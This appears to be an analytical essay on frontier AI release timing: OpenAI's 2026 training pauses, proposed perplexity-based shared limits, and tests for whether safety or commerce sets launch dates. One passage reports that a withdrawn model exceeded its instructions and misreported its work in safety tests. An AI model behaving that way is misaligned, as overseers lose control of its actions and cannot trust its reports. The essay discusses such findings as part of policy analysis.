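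Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing power. If that came out of a fixed budget for a training run, the run would shrink to about 83 per cent of its original size. Since the industry's largest runs grow fourfold each year, this amounts to a delay of about seven weeks, which is significant but which a leading company can bear.

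In September, Altman complained that earlier frameworks dealt mainly with finished models, which describes OpenAI's own framework fairly well. Its rules for Critical models did cover development, but they mainly required it to stop until the details had been worked out. According to Free Press Journal, Altman acknowledged that pacing means accepting slower progress, and that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

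OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, is more modest about the company's safety cases than Altman had been. OpenAI wants to require structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues, but it describes full safety cases, like those used in other safety-critical industries, as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

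OpenAI's second pause, in late September, must have ended at least in part by 17 November, when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on TechCrunch, says OpenAI stated that it accepted the competitive disadvantage of that pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI hasn't put a figure on that disadvantage. The same report says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident.

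Altman kept defending iterative deployment while these restrictions were in force. At the DealBook conference on 18 November, he said the company was balancing safety and progress and could not please everyone (凤凰网). On the same day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Altman's defence is a reason to release models at some point, but it doesn't help anyone choose between September and December. In practice, the new security requirements did more to settle the timing.

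### Limits that rivals would share

In early September, days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on a limit that none of them would cross until they could monitor their models better. He suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 to 40 per cent, and would reach about 50 per cent in that range.

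A shared limit needs a measure that is comparable across laboratories, and perplexity isn't. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that developers divide text into pieces differently, and that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,400 units. If one developer splits the passage into 1,500 pieces and the other into 2,000, their scores, measured as error per piece, are 0.93 and 0.70, and only the second appears to be approaching the dangerous range. OpenAI also measured its models on its internal code, so outsiders can't check the figures.

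Perplexity also misses improvements that come after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later, after the arrival of reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered almost none of that progress, which is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Mowshowitz still thanked OpenAI for publishing the numbers, which show competitors where it stands.

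The 30 November proposal by Altman and Brockman built on this idea and ties progress to demonstrated safeguards. Its limits could rise as safeguards improve, much like the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but nobody yet has the job of setting them. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and the company accepted that applying the standards would take some judgement, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports.

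If developers adopted such a rule, any developer without the evidence would have to stop, which the safety argument for release has not been enough to ensure. The rule does not yet bind anyone. OpenAI argues that common standards would protect careful companies from losing ground to rivals, which amounts to admitting that it is hard for a company to stay cautious alone. Its 2025 framework treated a careless rival as a reason to consider loosening OpenAI's own safeguards, but its 2026 proposal would respond by binding the rival too.

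### Telling a safety schedule from a commercial one

A delay doesn't prove that safety set the date, because companies also delay products that don't work. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of DevDay, its conference for software developers, after the model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The timing was awkward, which suggests that the concern was serious. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about its customers might have dropped it too. Some other observations separate the two motives better:

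- Before a release, the company publishes what it wants to learn and what finding would delay the next model.
- Gaps between releases grow after bad surprises, and don't shrink when a rival launches something.
- When outside testers need more time, the launch moves.
- The company restricts its own use of a risky model, and slows work on its successor, as well as limiting sales.

Claude Opus 4.6 does poorly on the third of these. Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to Chen, it declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. AISI had three working days, and its American counterpart had one week. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. It disclosed all this itself, its own staff had also tested the model, and the lack of a formal assessment from Apollo is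 not evidence that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic didn't delay the launch to give the testers more time, and the model came out 73 days after the previous Opus, in line with the company's usual schedule.

GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that safety affects release decisions. The model had finished training well before its launch, and OpenAI restricted its own staff's use of it and held back its largest planned training run. A company interested only in sales would have had little reason to do either, since customers don't benefit directly from a pause in the company's own research. The Tribune quotes Altman acknowledging an "obvious tension" between excitement about Astra and the need for caution. But OpenAI launched Astra only two days after confirming its Critical rating. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which would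 have left at most eight weeks to learn from Astra's users first. OpenAI's concern about safety changed how it handled Astra in August, but the October plan looks like an ordinary product schedule.
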